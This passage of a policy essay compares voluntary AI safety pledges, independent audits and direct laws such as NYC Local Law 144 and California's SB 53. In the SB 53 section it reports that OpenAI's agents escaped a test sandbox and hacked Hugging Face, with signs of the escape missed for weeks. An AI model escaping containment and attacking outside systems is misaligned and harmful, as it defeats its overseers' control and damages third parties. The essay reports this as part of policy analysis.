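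OpenAI is covering Transluce's computing costs, equipment and workspace but paying it nothing more, and Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but no other payment. This removes the most obvious financial pressure on the testers. Charitable funding can support a few pilots, but it probably couldn't sustain regular tests of every widely used model.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body under federal oversight that would accredit auditors, help fund them through industry fees, and assign them to audits. This would keep an auditor's verdict from affecting its chances of another contract, much as random assignment and central payment did in the Gujarat trial. California's new law on independent verification organizations, by contrast, lets developers choose and pay their own. The clearinghouse's weakness is that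 its fees would be opt-in, so a developer that disliked its assigned auditor could stop paying. A government could discourage this by buying AI only from developers that take part.

Independent funding doesn't ensure that auditors test the right things. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most important causes of harm or do more to protect AI companies than people. It cites New York City's 2021 law on audits of hiring software, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. A self-harm certificate that covered only single messages in English could also be too narrow, since a developer could advertise it to parents whose children talk to the chatbot for hours.

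Brundage and colleagues want auditors to make such limits visible by stating one of four assurance levels:

- At level 1, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI.
- Level 2 requires more access to non-public information, less trust in the company's statements and a broader look at the whole company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
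- Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

The paper also proposes a nonprofit "auditor of auditors," modeled on the board that inspects American accounting firms. The government would approve the nonprofit's standards, and the nonprofit could revoke auditors' accreditation. Several of the paper's authors work for organizations that assess AI, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and would benefit if more developers had to undergo audits. But the levels require auditors to admit how little they can currently guarantee, which doesn't help them sell their services.

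The scale measures confidence in an audit, not how well a model behaves, so a certificate would need to state both an assurance level and a failure rate. Most of the testing for the self-harm clause could be done at level 1, because the certifier can observe the replies directly. The certifier would need something closer to level 2 to confirm that the developer hadn't trained the model on the test cases and that real users were getting the version it had tested.

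## The record of voluntary pledges and direct rules for AI

AI companies have kept many of their promises to governments, but have also loosened many of the safety commitments they wrote for themselves, often without saying which ones. Direct rules have had problems too. New York City's law on hiring software in effect let employers decide whether it applied to them, and California's law on advanced AI did not require OpenAI to report that its agents had hacked another company. There is still very little evidence on how either approach affects what chatbots say to ordinary users.

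### Promises to the White House

In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust. Apple joined them in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the commitments, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models to find flaws. The evidence came from what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

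The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83% and Apple worst with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model. They averaged 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but its scores for individual companies average 17%.) The next-lowest score was 34%, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, by signing agreements that let a federal institute test their models. The best result, 92% for labeling AI-generated sound and images, is inflated because half of the companies made no models that generate sound or images and passed automatically.

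These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company might guard its model weights well but say little about it for security reasons. Meta's work with child-safety groups earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect. There was also no baseline for what companies would have done without the pledges. Every company reported its models' capabilities, for example, but most would have done so anyway to attract customers.

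Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments as well as the companies. The White House set up no way to monitor compliance, and some of the wording, such as "advancing privacy," was too vague to show what would count as keeping the promise. None of the 30 indicators measured how a model answers a person in distress.

### Commitments that companies rewrite themselves

Twelve developers have published safety frameworks, which set out how they will test their models for severe dangers and what they will do if they find any. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of these documents. Of 306 existing commitments that companies materially changed, 230 (75%) became weaker, disappeared or moved out of the framework.

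This share excludes 173 commitments that companies added. If every addition counts as a strengthening, just under half of all the changes were weakenings. That figure is much less alarming, though a new commitment doesn't necessarily make up for one that a company has dropped.

Readers often could not easily notice the changes. Zhu examined eight revisions that companies had explained in a changelog or announcement, and found that the explanations did not properly identify 64% of the material changes. The figure was 30% under a more lenient standard, which required only a mention of the general type of commitment. Companies omitted changes that weakened a commitment more often than changes that strengthened one (70% against 52% under the strict standard). Google DeepMind, for instance, had defined one danger threshold as a substantial acceleration of AI research and gave a doubling of the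 2020–2024 pace as an example. It later removed the number and referred only to historical rates, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its thresholds.

The direction of these findings is more reliable than the exact percentages. Language models made by Anthropic, one of the companies in the study, checked the coding, and Zhu settled the disputed cases alone. Most disagreements were about whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part. Zhu draws no conclusion about motives, since the people who write a changelog may just be more interested in what is new.

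The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to a danger threshold. Some companies now make a pause depend on what competitors do. This is understandable, because a company that pauses alone loses business and may not make anyone safer, but it means the public can rely least on a pledge when keeping it would hurt the company most.

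The index itself is weaker evidence. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The Future of Life Institute reports that the best grade for current harms, the domain closest to everyday behavior, was a B-. The experts chose their own weights, and the institute campaigns for stricter AI rules. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores also don't certify how safely any individual model performs.

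### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Some companies go beyond pledges and pay an outside body to certify their AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard published in December 2023. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025, and several large cloud companies are also certified.

The company first decides which products and departments the certificate will cover. It assesses the risks of its systems and their effects on people, then chooses controls from a list and justifies the ones it leaves out. A private certification body reads the documents, interviews staff and samples records to see whether the company follows its own procedures. The certificate lasts three years, and the certification body normally returns each year for a shorter check. The company chooses and pays the certification body. Accreditation organizations can check that body's competence,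 but no AI regulator has to approve its verdict.

For OpenAI's clause on self-harm, an auditor would ask who is responsible for the risk, how the company assessed it and what staff did after complaints. These questions are sensible because a company that can't answer them will probably repeat its mistakes. But the auditor doesn't have to test the model, and the standard sets no maximum failure rate. A company could therefore keep its certificate after recording that its chatbot mishandles one in ten suicidal users, if it also wrote a plan to improve.

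No public study appears to have compared the behavior of models from certified and uncertified companies.

### New York City's audits of hiring software

*Local Law 144 of 2021* (City of New York, 2021) is the best-documented attempt to require AI audits. The city began enforcing it on July 5, 2023. An employer that uses automated software to screen candidates must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the software at least ten business days before using it. *NYC Local Law 144* (Langley, 2026) puts the penalty for a first violation at $500.

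The audit mainly compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and races. If the software recommends 40% of men and 30% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. American employment specialists often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city set no pass mark. An employer can publish a poor ratio and keep using the software, as long as it doesn't break other discrimination laws.

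For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for audits and notices from 391 employers. The students found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because the city's rules cover software only if it plays a large enough part in the decision, for example if its score outweighs every other criterion. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" because an employer that believes its recruiters decide for themselves can skip the audit without telling anyone, and an outsider can't check.

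Nearly all the published audits showed ratios above 0.8. That could mean the software was fair, or that employers with worse results decided the law didn't apply to them.

The city might have found out which explanation was right, but its enforcement was weak. In December 2025 the state comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of the city department that enforces the law. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations in a review of 32 companies, while the department had found one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective."

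The department had particular trouble when employers disclosed neither their software nor an audit, according to a press release that 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. The department also relied too much on complaints, since applicants who don't know that software rejected them have no reason to complain. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the department reviewed the bias audits inadequately and has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

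The law's record is only partial evidence against direct rules, because the city left the auditing to unlicensed private firms that employers choose and pay. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that the city's rules also left auditors to decide how to get access to the software and how to interpret the evidence. Still, lenient auditors can't have been the main problem if so few employers published an audit. A law on AI models could avoid the worst of these problems by defining its scope with facts that officials can verify, such as a chatbot's number of users.

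### California's SB 53 in its first year

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework for catastrophic risks and follow it. The state prescribes no particular standards, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, so developers choose their own safeguards. The law firm O'Melveny notes that the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation.

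The law probably improved what developers publish. The Future of Life Institute found that five of them, including xAI and Meta, issued fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Developers must also justify material changes within 30 days, but this requirement hasn't made the changes easier to find. Zhu's strict measure of unidentified changes was 60% for revisions before the law took effect and 67% for later ones, though the rise means little because there were only three revisions before and five after. A justification explains why a framework changed, and Zhu suggests that developers should also have to list every change.

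In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation of a violation. It said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI rejected this reading of the framework but admitted that the wording was ambiguous. OpenAI said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it released with the model. Making a company's promises legally binding achieves little if the company can decide what they mean when it wants to release a product, as OpenAI did here.

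SB 53 faced a bigger test in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. The law requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, but a state official told lawmakers that this one "did not meet the threshold," according to Mission Local. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the requirement covers incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, but not the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The public learned of the hack from the two companies. The chair of the Assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

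Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had warned that the law had no systematic way to verify compliance and would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

The Attorney General did act, but under older laws. In September, the California Attorney General's Office announced that it had subpoenaed OpenAI for information (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state sued in November. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* invokes general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, and alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. The court has not yet tested these allegations.

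Mission Local reports that the outside researchers whom OpenAI let in agreed not to examine how well its safeguards worked or how it had responded. They could study only the period from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. Public authority made a difference here because a state with subpoena power doesn't have to accept such terms. But a lawsuit is a poor substitute for a clear standard set in advance, because it comes only after the damage.

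*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends SB 53 as a first step. It argues that the law relies on companies to manage risks because they have most of the expertise, lets the state verify their claims, and produces evidence for better rules later. So far that evidence is mainly about gaps in the law itself, but California is using it. In an order of September 18, Governor Newsom asked state agencies for recommendations on compulsory independent verification and wider incident reporting (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). The Attorney General and a state senator have since introduced a stricter bill, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026).

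### Rules on what chatbots say

Direct rules on everyday chatbot behavior are too new to judge. New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025, and California's SB 243 followed in January 2026. Both require a protocol for suicidal users, but neither specifies how often a chatbot may fail.

From July 2027, California operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. That count could mislead because it would include replies that offer only a hotline, which OpenAI's standard treats as violations. California also lets injured users sue, and those lawsuits may do more to expose bad replies. States can also use general consumer law, as Florida did in June 2026 when it sued OpenAI over ChatGPT and minors (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Complaint*, 2026).

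The European Commission has stronger powers. It can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand documents and test the models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It appears to have issued no fines in the first four months of holding these powers, but that is too short a time to tell whether it is being patient or weak. The duties it can enforce also cover little of how a model should answer a distressed user.

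China's regulators have gone furthest in prescribing AI behavior. Their December 2025 draft rules for human-like AI services would require staff to take over the conversation when a user explicitly talks of suicide, and services to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. Services with at least a million registered users would need a security assessment. These duties are specific enough to test, but there seem to be no independent figures on whether Chinese services meet such requirements.

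China also shows most clearly how governments can use direct rules for political censorship. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values," so the government that requires chatbots to protect suicidal users also controls which political opinions they may express. American and European constitutions would block much of this, but any government that writes detailed rules for chatbots will be somewhat tempted to use them to protect itself from criticism.

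### How the best arguments for each side hold up

The best argument for direct rules is that a company can't opt out when compliance becomes expensive, and that elected lawmakers decide what the public is owed. The abandoned pause pledges support the first point, as does the fact that far more games published loot box odds under Chinese law than under Apple's rule in Britain.

But a law binds only the firms that officials can identify and are willing to pursue. New York City's law formally applied to every employer, yet it produced 18 audits among 391 employers. SB 53's main duties don't apply to smaller developers. The industry can also influence what a law requires. KQED reports that Newsom signed SB 53 only after its author had softened it to overcome the industry's objections.

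Voluntary standards have two advantages, speed and knowledge. OpenAI can revise its Model Spec whenever it likes, whereas Moses notes that California bills usually take effect in the January after they pass. If lawmakers pass the new bill in 2027, it would ordinarily apply from January 2028, about a year and a half after the Hugging Face attack. The legislature can shorten the delay with an urgency clause, but that requires a two-thirds vote.

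Whether speed helps the public depends on whether the changes strengthen or weaken commitments. On severe risks, many changes have weakened them. The record on everyday behavior looks better. By OpenAI's own tests, its newer models follow the Model Spec more often than GPT-4o did, and OpenAI added its principles for teenagers without waiting for a regulator. This is the strongest evidence for voluntary standards, though only OpenAI assessed the results. OpenAI also faced lawsuits and new state laws, so its improvements may not have been entirely voluntary.

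Developers know things that lawmakers miss. OpenAI's first security employee told KQED that work there had covered models hacking through a company's own infrastructure. Yet this knowledge did not prevent the attack, and SB 53's definition of an incident does not reflect it. A company may also share its expertise only when that suits its interests. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 and asked for a stronger version after the hack. Fortune (2026) quotes an expert who thought tougher rules might also help OpenAI by holding back its competitors.

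Experts also move between regulators and AI companies. Of the people who wrote or advised on *Trust but Verify*, one now works for the California office that receives incident reports, one for Anthropic and one for OpenAI. Regulators need such people, but hiring them brings the same conflicts of interest that certifiers face.

| Question | Voluntary pledges and standards | Direct rules | Missing evidence |
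|---|---|---|---|
| Do they detect violations? | Weak: outsiders see mostly what companies publish | Weak in New York City and California | Results of the European Commission's powers to test models |
| Is the checker independent? | Weak: companies judge themselves or pay their auditor | Mixed: officials are independent on paper, but New York City's employers hire their own auditors | How much the industry influences AI regulators |
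| Do they cover the whole market? | Weak: firms can decline or withdraw | Mixed: binding, but with size limits and loopholes | How many chatbot operators follow the new state laws |
| Do they update quickly? | Strong on speed, but many changes are weakenings | Weak: usually a year or more | Whether faster updates reduce harm |
| Are they publicly accountable? | Weak: no right to comment or appeal | Strong: public debate, votes and courts | Whether users know their rights |
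| Do failures have consequences? | Weak: mainly bad publicity | Mixed: penalties exist, with little use so far | Outcomes of the lawsuits against OpenAI, and any European fines |

The ratings for direct rules reflect new laws with few staff to enforce them, and some could improve quickly. A government could improve detection without private certifiers. It could hire its own testers, send thousands of messages to every widely used chatbot and publish the failure rates, much as the FTC sent teenagers into game stores. It would still need enough specialists to write good tests, and access to the developers' records to learn whether the results matched real use.
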